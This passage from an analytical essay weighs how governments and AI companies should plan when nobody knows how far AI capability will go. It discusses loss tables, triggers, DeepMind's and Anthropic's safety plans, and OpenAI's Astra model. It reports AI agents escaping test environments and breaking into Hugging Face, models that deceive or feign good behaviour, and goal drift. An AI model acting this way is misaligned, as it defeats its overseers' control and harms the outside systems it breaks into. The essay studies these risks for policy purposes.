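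This is a good reply if the probability is 5%, but Bengio doesn't say how low it could fall before the reply fails. Jones's calculation suggests that, in his central case, the best amount to spend on reducing the risk is zero when the chance of extinction over ten years is below about 0.24%. A 5% risk spread evenly over a century is about 0.5% a decade, roughly twice that level. But the median superforecaster in the 2022 tournament put the risk at only 0.38% by 2100, or about 0.05% a decade, which under Jones's other assumptions would justify spending nothing.

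Advocates of precaution can still defend spending at such low probabilities by making the loss larger, for example by counting everyone who might live in the future. In the table, preparing has a threshold of about 0.07 because it saves 140 in the high state. If it saved 140 million, the threshold would fall to about one in 14 million. The decision would then depend almost entirely on the size of the loss, which is what the critics objected to. A one in 14 million chance that AI destroys humanity is also no use as a guide if safety research might be equally likely to cause the disaster, perhaps by helping someone build a more dangerous system.

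So the probability below which Bengio's reply fails is higher for more burdensome measures. The reply also fails for any measure once we can no longer tell whether the measure would reduce the risk or increase it. At a probability of 5%, the reply easily justifies research into ways of controlling AI, but a ban would need a separate argument.

The 5% is also less reliable than it looks. Bengio trusts it only "to some extent", much as he would trust economists' long-range predictions, and doesn't think it should decide policy alone. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a forecaster who reports 1% even when the true chance is one in a million, to show how hard it would be to discover that such figures were far too high. Still, the 5% would have to be about ten times too high for the risk per decade to be as low as the superforecasters' estimate.

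### Whether international law already requires precaution

Druzin and colleagues argue that states already have a legal duty to reduce the risk of extinction from AI. They write that most experts who warn of this risk claim only that it is unclear and so can't be dismissed, not that it is high. This is close to the no-consensus argument, and Druzin and colleagues use the precautionary principle to argue that such uncertainty creates a duty to act.

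They argue that the precautionary principle began in environmental law but now also covers health and dangerous technologies, and that it applies even when scientists disagree about whether a threat exists, as scientists do about AI. They add that courts can enforce it through human rights law, which obliges states to protect life. They cite the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, which in 2011 told states that sponsor seabed mining to take precautions where there are "plausible indications of potential risks". In 2009 the European Court of Human Rights also relied on the principle when it ruled against Romania for failing to assess certain industrial risks properly.

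The first step is the weakest. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge in their notes that a World Trade Organization panel found in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognised precaution as a general principle of international law. The legal scholar Arie Trouwborst thinks that in general international law the principle covers only the environment. Druzin and colleagues think it would be logical to make AI developers show that they understand the dangers of their products before selling them, but they concede that reversing the burden of proof in this way has too little international support so far.

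The law better supports a more modest claim, that states may take precautions when experts disagree. In a trade dispute about asbestos, the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body ruled that a government setting health policy may rely in good faith on a minority scientific view if its source is qualified and respected. By analogy, a country that restricted imports of certain AI systems could perhaps cite Bengio in its legal defense even if most researchers disagreed with him, but that would not show the restrictions were wise.

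Even a legal duty might not require much. Under the tribunal's rulings, states mainly have to take care and share information about risks. Rio's "cost-effective measures" also leave the goal open, since cost-effectiveness means reaching a goal as cheaply as possible. Sunstein, whom opponents of AI regulation often quote, accepts a large margin of safety against catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate, and he too wants governments to achieve it as cheaply as possible.

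Druzin and colleagues say there is no reason to think that human intelligence is the upper limit, "or that there is any limit to intelligence at all". The first claim is well supported. The second doesn't show that intelligence has no limit, but their argument doesn't require that, because AI could be dangerous long before it reached a limit.

### A threshold that nobody can apply

Most versions of the principle call for action only when the evidence passes some threshold. McClelland (2026), in *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness*, argues that such a threshold is useless if nobody can tell which side of it a case falls on. In the debate over whether AI systems can be sentient, meaning able to have good or bad experiences, supporters of precaution say that we should take inexpensive steps to protect any system with a high enough chance of sentience. But experts disagree about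 what would count as a sign of consciousness and whether the signs we use for animals apply to machines. Any estimate therefore has such a wide margin of error that we can't be confident whether a system is above or below the threshold.

McClelland finds the same problem in a stricter proposal, that we should avoid building any AI whose consciousness is uncertain. Some people are confident that today's language models are not conscious, while others think this is uncertain, so they can't agree on which systems the rule would forbid.

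The three experts' credences in the high state raise a similar difficulty. They range from 0.02 to 0.60, and the threshold for preparing is about 0.07, so the range alone doesn't show whether a government has reached it. The range does show that the government hasn't reached 0.69, the threshold for choosing restriction over preparation, because every credence is lower. If the sceptic's credence rose from 0.02 to 0.08, the range would also show that the government should prepare, though the experts would still disagree almost as much as before.

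McClelland's own solution is to ask an easier question. We may never know whether an AI is conscious, but we might find out whether it has states that would feel good or bad if it were. He compares this to colour vision in sharks. Their eyes can't tell colours apart, so we know they don't experience colour, whether or not they are conscious. In the same way, an AI without such states can't suffer.

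Capability is easier to study than consciousness because researchers can watch what a system does. For example, they can test whether this year's best model can carry out a month-long research project without help. But they can't observe today whether AI capabilities will level off in 2040, so a precautionary rule that depends on the answer will be as hard to apply as one that depends on consciousness.

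## Plans that change when the evidence changes

A government that can't tell whether AI will level off by 2040 can take some steps now and decide on others later, after seeing how AI develops. The loss table leaves out this option because in it the government chooses only once, before it has learned anything.

### Looking for the futures where a plan fails

Water agencies have a similar problem, since they plan decades ahead without knowing how much rain will fall. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes robust decision making, a method used for such cases at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. Analysts using this method begin with a plan and search for the futures in which it would fail, whereas analysts traditionally begin with a forecast and choose the plan that suits it best.

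In 2005 a water agency in Southern California planned to meet growing demand by using 75% more groundwater and 600% more recycled water. It had not considered climate change, so two years later RAND researchers helped it reassess the plan. The agency chose to count the plan as a failure if its total cost, including the cost of any shortages, was at least 20% above the original estimate. The researchers then simulated the plan in 200 futures that differed in climate, the price of imported water and how well the agency met its recycling targets. The plan failed in nearly 120 of them.

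The researchers then looked for what the failures had in common. Only three of six uncertain factors mattered, and only in combination: at least 10% less rain, at least 3% less of it soaking down to the aquifers, and larger effects of climate change on imported water than the agency expected. The researchers kept the plan's first steps but had the agency compare projected supply and demand every five years and act if the gap had grown too large. This change alone cut failures to about 30. The agency chose a version that also included more recycling and more storage of water from wet years, which reduced failures to 25.

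Lempert and colleagues report that the agency won support for this plan even from customers who doubted climate change. This makes the method attractive for AI, because people who disagree about the limits of its capability can discuss a plan without first agreeing on a forecast.

The loss table can show the same steps on a small scale. Minimax regret favoured preparing in the original table, but that comparison covered only two futures. Suppose the government also doesn't know whether its preparations will grow into the licensing system that raises the loss from preparing needlessly to 50, or whether safety research will hardly help, so that preparing still leaves a loss of 190 in the high state. The regrets are then:

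| | AI levels off, no licences | AI levels off, licences | AI goes far, research works | AI goes far, research hardly helps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on as usual | 0 | 0 | 160 | 160 |
| Prepare | 10 | 50 | 20 | 150 |
| Restrict AI | 55 | 55 | 0 | 0 |
| Revised plan | 10 | 10 | 20 | 10 |

If a regret above 30 counts as failure, each of the first three plans fails in two of the four futures. Minimax regret now favours restricting AI, because preparing could lead to a regret of 150. But the government can do better with the revised plan in the last row, which rules out licences from the start and commits it to restricting AI if tests show that safety research isn't working. If those tests come in time, the government loses 10 on the research and 40 on the restrictions, only 10 more than if it had restricted AI from the beginning. The revised plan doesn't fail in any of the four futures.

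If a plan fails in two of four futures, that doesn't mean it has a 50% chance of failing, because the count depends on how the possibilities are divided, as does a probability from Alexander's rule. The water agency also had a model of its own supplies, but nobody has an equally good model of how AI research, regulation and misuse affect one another. *Tactical and Operational Exploratory Modeling for AI*, a proposal on an online forum, suggests building a model that several think tanks could share and using it to generate thousands of scenarios.

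Even a rough model can show which assumption a conclusion depends on. In 2007 the US Congress was deciding whether to renew a federal guarantee for insurers against losses from terrorist attacks. Two government bodies estimated that the guarantee would cost taxpayers money, but they assumed that without it Congress would pay nothing to uninsured owners after a large attack. RAND researchers tried every level of compensation from zero to 100% and found that the guarantee would save taxpayers money at almost any level above zero. A plan for AI could depend just as heavily on the assumption that progress will stop at the human level.

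Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy*, propose a similar aim for American AI policy. They want the United States to avoid strategic disaster whatever course AI takes and to keep its options open, rather than race towards advanced AI or slow it down.

### Measures that help either way

The easiest parts of such a plan to defend are no-regret measures, which are worth taking however capable AI can become. Narayanan and Kapoor, in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, sort measures to make society more resilient to AI into four groups, and they expect the first three to help whatever AI becomes.

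The first group protects things that society needs anyway, such as a free press and fair labour markets. The second builds the ability to respond, for example by hiring technical experts into government, funding research on risks, and requiring transparency from developers of high-stakes systems. The third contains more direct protections, including early-warning systems, defences against known risks, and legal protection for whistleblowers and outside researchers.

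The fourth group includes more competition between developers, several regulators instead of one, and open release. These measures would help if AI remains a normal technology but might make a superintelligent AI harder to control. By supporting them, Narayanan and Kapoor therefore go beyond no-regret measures and rely partly on their forecast.

In the original loss table, preparing isn't strictly a no-regret measure either, because the government loses 10 if AI levels off. It would become one if the same spending brought a benefit worth more than 10 in that case. For example, the people a government hires to test new models might also find flaws in the software that hospitals use. Even a measure that is worth taking in every future can be a worse use of money than something else.

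Narayanan and Kapoor would also judge every policy partly by how much people would learn from it. Releasing a model openly lets outsiders study its risks, and keeping it on a company's own computers makes its use easier to monitor. A government that intends to revise its plan may find such information worth obtaining even if it does not make AI safer in the meantime.

### What opposed forecasters agreed on

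In November 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor tested how far people who disagree about AI could agree on no-regret measures. They wrote a joint essay with three of the people behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and soon becomes superintelligent. Nicholas Carlini, an AI researcher, brought the group together and wrote the first draft.

The three *AI 2027* forecasters gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for "strong AGI", meaning AI that can do virtually everything the best humans can, but faster and more cheaply, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor expected people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years. Yet these five people and Carlini set out eleven points of agreement, about half of them on policy, in Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

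They all wanted more research on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to behave as people intend, but agreed that nobody should rely on it as the only defence. They opposed letting today's AI control critical systems such as nuclear weapons. They wanted independent auditors to examine the most advanced systems during and after training, and governments to hire people who understand the technology. They also agreed that very rapid progress made secretly by a company would be dangerous and that governments should watch for it, although Narayanan and Kapoor doubted that AI research could speed itself up that much.

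So people with opposed forecasts can support the same policies, including specific ones. But these people disagreed much less about the next few years than about the long run. All of them thought strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029. At a workshop in July 2025, three of them had spent two days looking for strongly held disagreements about the near future, and were surprised to find none. People can more easily agree on what to do this year when they have similar expectations for the next.

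The list also leaves out a pause, licences and limits on open release, which are the most disputed measures. Even where the two sides agree on a measure, they might disagree about how much of it is needed. The *AI 2027* forecasters think alignment is essential because they expect other ways of controlling AI to fail once it is superhuman, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor expect those other ways to provide much of the control. The two sides would probably divide a fixed budget differently.

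In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor say that a middle ground between the two views is hard to find. The joint essay instead presents an overlap of things that both sides already wanted for their own reasons. The participants also agreed that the development and deployment of strong AGI within a decade would count against Narayanan and Kapoor, who accept that their view would then have failed, or at least stopped being useful. The group planned to keep working on measurements that could help distinguish the two futures sooner.

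### Triggers

A plan can use such a measurement as a trigger, an observation chosen in advance that sets off a specified action. In AI policy, most triggers are if-then commitments, which Holden Karnofsky explains in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). Under these commitments, if a model has a certain dangerous capability, the developer must delay it until certain protections are in place.

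Karnofsky's main example is a model that could guide someone with no expertise through making a chemical or biological weapon. Once a model can do this, its developer may release it only if even a determined user would reliably fail to get such help from it. The developer must also store the model where terrorists would be very unlikely to be able to steal it. A developer that can't meet these conditions shouldn't even keep the model. In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, Karnofsky (2024) suggests six capabilities that might deserve such advance preparation.

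Testing for the capability directly would mean asking novices to build a weapon, with and without the model's help. Nobody would do that, so testers use substitutes. They might give people laboratory tasks of similar difficulty with a harmless microbe, or ask the model questions about biology. Answering the questions is much easier than helping to build a weapon, so a model that fails probably can't help, but a model that passes may still be far from able to. Testers can also underestimate a model by prompting it badly, or overestimate it because it has memorised similar questions. Karnofsky therefore suggests leaving a buffer, so that the protections take effect when a model gets near the dangerous capability rather than only when it clearly has it.

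People can follow such a rule without knowing how capable AI can become. Those who expect the capability soon can support the rule for the protections it would soon bring, while those who think AI will level off first can support it because they expect it to require little more than regular tests.

They still have to agree on who interprets the results. Companies made most of the early commitments themselves, and a company that declares a threshold reached may then have to pay for expensive protections or stop work. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic gave this incentive not to declare thresholds as one reason for rewriting its safety policy in 2026. An outside tester would have less reason to overlook a crossed threshold, but would need access to the models before release.

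### Waiting for a warning

A trigger can also be an excuse for doing nothing until it goes off. Suppose the government in the loss table carries on as usual and prepares only if it gets a warning that AI is about to go far beyond human experts. Let t be the probability that, in the high state, the warning comes early enough for the government to prepare as well as it could have done now. Assume for the moment that there are no false alarms. At a credence of 0.24, the expected losses are

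wait: 0.24 × [60t + 200(1 − t)] = 48 − 33.6t

prepare now: 22.

Waiting is better only if t is above 26/33.6, or about 0.77. The government would need to be fairly sure of getting a timely warning, because preparing needlessly loses so little.

How reliable a warning must be to justify waiting depends on the credence in the high state. At a credence of 0.13, the probability of a timely warning, t, must be above 0.52, while at 0.60 it must be above 0.95. The sceptic, at 0.02, would prefer waiting even if no warning ever came. So even if people agree on a trigger, those who disagree about the ceiling will still disagree about how reliable the warning has to be.

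False alarms make waiting less attractive. If there is a 30% chance of a warning even when AI is going to level off, t must be above 0.84 for waiting to be the better choice. Hurried preparations may also work less well. If late preparations reduce the loss in the high state only to 100, rather than 60, waiting has an expected loss of 24 even when a warning is certain to come, so the government should prepare now.

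More expensive measures give the opposite result. If preparing includes the licensing system, doing it now has an expected loss of 52.4, which is worse than carrying on. So if there are no false alarms, any chance of a useful warning is a reason to wait. A sensible government would start the research immediately and introduce licensing only if a warning came.

Restrictions need an especially reliable trigger. Suppose a government that has already prepared would also restrict AI after a warning, and that the losses from the two measures add up. After a timely warning in the high state, it would lose 50 instead of 60, but after a false alarm it would lose another 55 with no benefit. If its credence in the high state were 0.24 and the chance of a timely warning were 80%, a 5% chance of a false alarm would eliminate the expected gain. The government could tolerate more false alarms if it could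 lift mistaken restrictions within weeks, as the American government did with Anthropic's models in 2026.

### Late warnings and moved thresholds

According to *AI Risks* (2023), the roboticist Rodney Brooks thinks the dangers won't be sudden and people will see them coming in time to change course. If he is right, the probability of a timely warning, t, is close to 1, and waiting is reasonable even for someone who thinks the high state is fairly likely.

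Irving, by contrast, thinks the central disputes about AI will stay open until it is too late to change course. In an October 2026 TIME essay, he writes that what we do in the next two to ten years will decide whether humanity survives, and he warns against letting difficult debates crowd out urgent decisions. In an interview summarised by Tom Reed, he says his careful answer to when governments should slow the race to superintelligence is "sometime in the past", and his useful answer is now.

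A trigger doesn't require anyone to settle those disputes. Two people can disagree about whether AI will ever surpass the best scientists and still agree that this year's model completed a particular project. But they may disagree about the test instead. Anthropic (2026) found its own thresholds "far more ambiguous" than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer show that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that it was high either. Laboratory studies took so long that more powerful models were available by the time the studies finished. This is fairly direct evidence for Irving's view, at least for dangers that take months to measure.

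Slow institutions reduce t further, because a warning is useless if a legislature then needs three years to respond. A government can take the slow steps beforehand by passing the law, hiring the testers and giving a regulator powers that take effect only when the trigger is met. These steps are already preparation, so a good trigger is usually part of a prepared plan rather than a substitute for one.

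People can also move a threshold once AI reaches it. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on an online forum, asks readers to imagine commitments people might have written in 2020, such as pausing development if AI systems seemed to deceive people or feign good behaviour. Models have since done these things or come close, and developers have carried on. *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026) likewise tells governments not to wait for "another warning shot", implying that they have already ignored at least one.

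Moving a threshold is sometimes reasonable. Someone who set one in 2020 knew much less about these systems and might have chosen a warning sign that turned out to be harmless in a weak model. But the people who move a threshold usually have something to gain, and after the result is in, it is hard to tell whether they learned something or just found the change convenient. As Karnofsky points out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic could always revise its policy, although many people had the impression that it had bound itself. A firmer rule would allow changes only before a test, and would let someone other than the company whose model is being tested decide on them.

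The main reply to Irving is that early measures are based on little evidence and may go wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor think it is too hard to identify AI's risks before people use it, and they give examples of rules that could go wrong as a result. A law that treats all uses of AI in insurance as high-risk would cover software that only reads scanned forms as well as software that decides claims. A pause could stop researchers from studying models and learning what needs fixing.

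This reply is much stronger against a pause than against research or testing, which governments can easily redirect when they learn more. By Irving's argument, the government should prepare now if no warning will come in time, but with the losses in the table, it would still need a credence above 0.69 in the high state before it restricted AI. Someone who wants a pause now has to dispute those losses, for instance by arguing that safety research can't do much in the time available. If preparing reduced the loss in the high state only from 200 to 190, restricting would be the best choice at any credence above about 0.26.

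## How AI companies' plans treat an unknown ceiling

AI companies wrote most of the early triggers, usually as part of broader plans for developing advanced AI safely. Five questions help compare how these plans treat an unknown ceiling. Does the company state a belief about the ceiling? Does it give a probability? Does it justify its plan by ignorance of the ceiling, a trend or the size of the stakes? What is the highest level of capability it plans for? What would change the plan?

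### What Google DeepMind assumes

Google DeepMind's safety paper of April 2025 addresses the unknown ceiling most fully. Shah and colleagues see no "fundamental blockers" that would keep AI at the human level if developers continue with today's broad approach, so they treat capability above that level as "a serious possibility to prepare for". They don't predict that AI will far surpass people or say how probable that is.

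Calling something a serious possibility takes positive evidence, and their failed search for contrary arguments supplies only a little. Some of the rest comes from chess. Magnus Carlsen reached the highest rating of any human player, 2882, in 2014. Ten years later the best chess program had a rating of 3643. Under the Elo rating system, the stronger player's expected score, counting a draw as half a win, is

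1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)),

where d is the difference between the ratings. A difference of 761 points gives the program an expected score of 98.8%. This figure is less exact than it looks, because the programs earned their ratings mostly by playing one another, while Carlsen earned his against people. But nobody doubts which of them would win.

Shah and colleagues argue that AI is becoming more general, in response to the possible objection that the systems that surpassed people at chess, Go and predicting the shapes of proteins could each do only one thing. Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997, could only play chess. By 2024 a single OpenAI model, o1, scored better than 89% of competitors on a set of programming problems. It also ranked with the top 500 American students in a qualifying exam for the national mathematical olympiad and was more accurate than people with PhDs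 on graduate-level science questions.

Neither kind of evidence is enough alone. The clearly superhuman systems were narrow, and the general ones were still well below human experts at many tasks. Expecting general systems to become superhuman means assuming that both trends will continue until the same system is both general and superhuman. That extrapolation is reasonable but much less certain than the result of a chess match. Shah and colleagues also give a reason to prepare that doesn't depend on this extrapolation. Even if AI only matched people, developers could run it at a much larger scale and higher speed, and it might then achieve things that people can't.

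### From "plausible" to "prepare"

Google DeepMind comes closest to the no-consensus argument when it discusses how soon AI will become highly capable, rather than how capable it can become. Shah and colleagues find it plausible that by 2030 developers will have built AI that matches the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks, because published forecasts disagree and technology is hard to forecast. One researcher's median date for AI with an impact like the Industrial Revolution's was 2052, and two years later she moved it to 2040. Another forecast, based on general reasoning about past technologies and not on how AI works, gave only an 8% chance of human-level AI by 2036.

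They conclude from this spread that a safety plan should work at any time. So they focus on measures that a company could quickly add to how it already builds models, and leave out theoretical research that might take many years.

But they also cite a review of 95 predictions about AI, in which the experts contradicted one another and their predictions looked no different from those of non-experts. If that is still true, we can learn little from the spread of forecasts about when AI will arrive. Their historical examples don't favour early dates either, because they include errors in both directions. Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine" days before Leo Szilard thought of the chain reaction, and Herbert Simon wrote in 1960 that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years. The better argument for a plan that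 works whenever AI arrives is that a safeguard finished early can be kept until it is needed, while one finished too late may be useless.

Shah and colleagues reason in much the same way about the feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research. In the simple model they use, the efficiency of AI software, A, grows according to

(1/A) dA/dt = θA^(−β)I^λ,

where I is research effort, λ measures how much extra effort helps, β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find, and θ is a constant. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips. Research effort then rises in proportion to efficiency, so I = cA, where c is the amount of computing power, and

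dA/dt = θc^λA^(1 + λ − β).

If the ratio λ/β is above 1, efficiency grows faster than exponentially and the loop sustains itself. The study they rely on estimated the ratio at 0.83 for computer chess, with a standard error of 0.15. For four other kinds of software, including computer vision, the middle estimates were above 1, but not by a statistically significant margin.

They accept that this evidence is inconclusive and that the model exaggerates growth by leaving out the need for experiments, but they still conclude that runaway growth is plausible and that they should prepare for it. The equations alone can't justify preparing for it, because that depends on how much harm runaway growth could do. Dragan, Shah and colleagues (2025) write in their public summary, *Taking a responsible path to AGI*, that with a technology this powerful, "even a small possibility of harm must be taken seriously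 and prevented". Taken literally, this would require them to prevent every harm they could imagine, but the paper sets some possibilities aside.

### The evidence dilemma and what it postpones

For most risks, Shah and colleagues prefer to release a technology in stages, watch for problems and then fix them. Rules that come too early can do more harm than good. They cite US airline deregulation, which brought large economic benefits without making flying less safe. But this approach doesn't work when the first accident might devastate humanity. Physicists on the Manhattan Project, who worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, had to rule this out by calculation before they tested a bomb.

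But a company that prepares for a capability before it exists has little evidence to go on and may develop the wrong safeguards. Shah and colleagues call this the evidence dilemma, a term they take from the *International AI Safety Report*.

They sort risks by whether they can foresee how the dangerous capability would arise. They work now on the ones they can foresee, such as AI agents that act on a computer, models with concepts that people don't easily understand, and AI that does research much as human researchers do. They defer the rest until there is more evidence. The deferred risks include superintelligence, AI that edits its own weights, and "goal drift", in which a system's aims change because of what it learns while people are using it.

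The plan defers dealing with goal drift because Shah and colleagues think that models learn too little while in use for their aims to change in this way, and that they might not learn more without a major change in how developers design them. So although the plan rejects a human ceiling in general, it relies on a temporary ceiling for one ability. These positions are consistent, since Shah and colleagues give evidence for the temporary limit and say that researchers should watch for signs that it is disappearing, but the plan has a gap if nobody notices those signs in time.

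Deferral is safe only if dangerous capabilities don't appear without warning. Shah and colleagues therefore assume that progress is roughly continuous: general capabilities won't jump suddenly while computing power, data and research effort increase gradually. They can tolerate some surprises, if these aren't too large, frequent or general. One study they cite predicted scores on broad tests after a tenfold increase in computation, with errors of up to 20 percentage points. They also found only a few cases in which a model went from guessing on a task to getting more than 90% right in one step, and both of the cases they describe involved about a tenfold increase in computation.

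Because of this assumption, they plan only for capabilities that could arise in the "next several scales", meaning the next few large increases in the inputs to AI development. The assumption may be sound, but it limits only how much capability can jump relative to those inputs, not how fast the inputs grow. Suppose the plan covers a thousandfold increase in inputs. It would last three years if inputs grew tenfold a year, but only eighteen months if automated research raised that growth to a hundredfold a year.

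Shah and colleagues expect AI to speed up safety research too, but admit that it may help capability research more. For superintelligence they rely on bootstrapping, in which each generation of AI helps make the next one safe. This works only if the earlier AI has the aims its developers intended, because safeguards that stop a hostile model from doing severe harm can't make it do good safety research. Google DeepMind can therefore postpone most of the work on superintelligence only if it succeeds in giving earlier AI the intended aims.

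Anthropic seems less sure that it will get a warning. Its *Risk Report* (2026) lists the possibility that relevant capabilities "might change suddenly with scale" as a limitation of its case that Anthropic's models are safe. If capabilities did change suddenly, a company could miss the stage when it had planned to start work on a deferred risk.

A low ceiling on AI capability would disrupt Google DeepMind's plan less than a new route to high capability would. The plan would become less useful if today's methods stalled, without causing serious problems, but Shah and colleagues say they would have to "fundamentally reconsider" their approach if an entirely different way of building AI replaced those methods. Their evidence that today's methods will keep working covers only the period to 2030, partly because they can't make informed estimates much further ahead.

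### Anthropic's scenarios and thresholds

In its 2023 essay *Core Views on AI Safety*, Anthropic divided the future into scenarios according to how hard it would be to make advanced AI safe. In the optimistic scenarios, existing methods would nearly be enough. In the pessimistic ones, no method would work, and Anthropic's job would be to show this and warn the world. Since the company didn't know which scenario was real, it proposed a portfolio of research that would be useful across several of them. This resembles robust decision making, but applied to uncertainty about the difficulty of safety rather than about capability. For capability, Anthropic reasoned from the trend that more computation had so far brought fairly predictable improvements.

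The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, sets capability thresholds without predicting where AI progress will stop or how likely it is to go far. One threshold is the ability to significantly help people with only a basic technical background, such as a science degree, make chemical or biological weapons. The most advanced threshold concerns AI that can automate research, especially AI research.

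Anthropic will treat that threshold as met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost. It will also do so if the pace of AI progress has doubled, automation is a plausible main cause, and further acceleration seems likely. To illustrate doubling, Anthropic supposes that a normal year of progress has the same effect as using nine times as much computation. At twice the pace, developers would make two years' progress in one, which would have the same effect as using about 81 times as much.

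In July Anthropic clarified that the second test isn't met if AI only keeps progress steady when it would otherwise have slowed. So if ideas became harder to find and AI merely made up for it, Anthropic would not count this as the start of runaway improvement. The company has to measure whether AI is speeding up progress or only sustaining it, without having to predict this in advance. It admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

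Anthropic also plans only a short way ahead. It says it can't yet specify which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold or which protections will be enough. In 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each new safety level by the time it had models at the level below.

Competitors could change Anthropic's plan as much as any discovery about AI. Williams and Freund explain that under its original policy, Anthropic promised to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level. The company now separates what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. If it has a model that can automate AI research and is clearly ahead of its competitors, it will delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This commitment applies only while Anthropic has a significant lead.

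Anthropic's reason for continuing to develop AI is that if careful developers stop, careless ones will lead its development. That may be right, but any company in a race can make the same argument about its competitors. The argument applies whether AI levels off soon or far surpasses human abilities, so better evidence about the ceiling wouldn't settle whether it is right.

### When a company cannot rule out a danger

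In October 2024 Anthropic stopped relying on tests fixed in advance to assess new models and began requiring a positive case that a model was far enough from each threshold. This put the burden of proof on the claim that a model was safe, so uncertainty could be enough to require stronger protections.

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it had not found that the model could give significant help to someone making a weapon of mass destruction, but it could no longer rule this out as it had for earlier models. It therefore applied its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections. Anthropic says these include filters against dangerous uses, rewards for people who find ways around the filters, and security controls. It still promises protections at least this strong.

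OpenAI faced a similar question in August 2026 with a model called Astra. The company's Preparedness Framework, which dates from 2023, has a top risk level called "Critical". According to *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026), a model reaches this level in cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on difficult targets given only a general goal. OpenAI had put every earlier model at a lower level.

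After a few days of tests, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out" that its model Astra was at the Critical level. It paused some work on the model, isolated its test computers, and limited the model's access to networks and tools. OpenAI later said it had also paused certain training. Less than four weeks after the announcement, Kovacs reported in *OpenAI’s Astra Crosses ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold After Finding Zero-Days* (2026) that OpenAI had concluded Astra had reached the Critical level.

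Both companies concluded only that their models might be dangerous, much as Larry concludes only that his gun might be loaded, so neither was arguing from ignorance. They also had test results indicating that danger was more likely than before, and they could relax their precautions if they turned out to be wrong. Nobody can rule out anything completely, so in practice "can't rule out" has to mean that the chance is above some low threshold. Suppose needless protections would lose 1 unit of value and needed protections would gain 49. By the formula for the threshold probability, a company should then protect any model with more than a 2% chance of being dangerous.

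Both cases concerned what an existing model could do, which is narrower and easier to test than the question of where progress will end. OpenAI could run Astra against real software and check whether the flaws it found were genuine. But such rules don't help with decisions people must make years before the model exists.

The protections also have to work during testing, when the company doesn't yet know how dangerous a model is. Constantin reports that in the three weeks before the announcement, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating escaped from their test environments at least three times and once broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had deliberately weakened its safeguards for these tests, and according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the company said that Astra was not involved in the break-in. OpenAI's *Pacing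 model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published eleven days after the announcement, covers the security of research environments and closer monitoring as well as research on alignment.

### Warnings that serve the company

AI companies have a commercial interest in high forecasts, which can help them sell products as well as raise money. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI regards selling AI for defence against hackers as a critical source of revenue. A warning that Astra may be able to break into well-protected systems is also good advertising to the owners of such systems.

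One way to judge such warnings is by what the company gives up. OpenAI slowed Astra's development and then gave only a handful of partners access to its most advanced hacking abilities. Anthropic went further in November 2026, when it paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Companies that cared only about sales would be unlikely to take such steps, although restricted access can also make a product seem more desirable.

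A different complaint is that companies propose policies too slow for their own forecasts. Early in 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, estimated that "powerful AI" was one or two years away. He recommended starting with transparency laws for AI companies, which would give lawmakers evidence for stricter rules later. In Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up*, the journalist Shakeel Hashim replied that California had passed such a law only in September 2025, nearly three years after the launch of ChatGPT. Since a fairly mild law had taken that long, he saw no reason to expect binding ones within a year. He thought the mismatch made it easy to dismiss Amodei's warnings as hype meant to shape regulation in Anthropic's favour.

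The mismatch doesn't prove that Amodei doubted his forecast, since he may have thought that Congress would pass nothing stronger or that a badly written law would be worse than none. But Hashim is right that a plan should fit the forecast behind it. Gathering evidence first is reasonable for someone unsure whether AI will become very capable, but it leaves little time to use the evidence if they expect very powerful AI within two years.

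Amodei has since moved some way towards his critics. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes laws that would require audits and outside evaluators inside companies, and would set speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. He still considers a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. OpenAI also wants governments to act urgently, but its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* says only that the company will share concrete proposals on the pace of development "soon".

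Amodei calls his list "an early outline". If Congress took as long to turn the list into law as California took to legislate on transparency, it would finish in autumn 2029, more than a year after the latest date in his forecast.

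## How governments and advisory bodies treat an unknown ceiling

Governments have to plan for AI without seeing the models that companies are still developing. Britain's Government Office for Science, which advises ministers, described this problem in October 2023 in *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)*. The office also warned that many of the people who expected human-level AI soon had a commercial interest in it, and that independent experts generally couldn't look inside the models.

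The five questions about the companies' plans apply to public documents too.

### Britain's "insufficient evidence to rule out"

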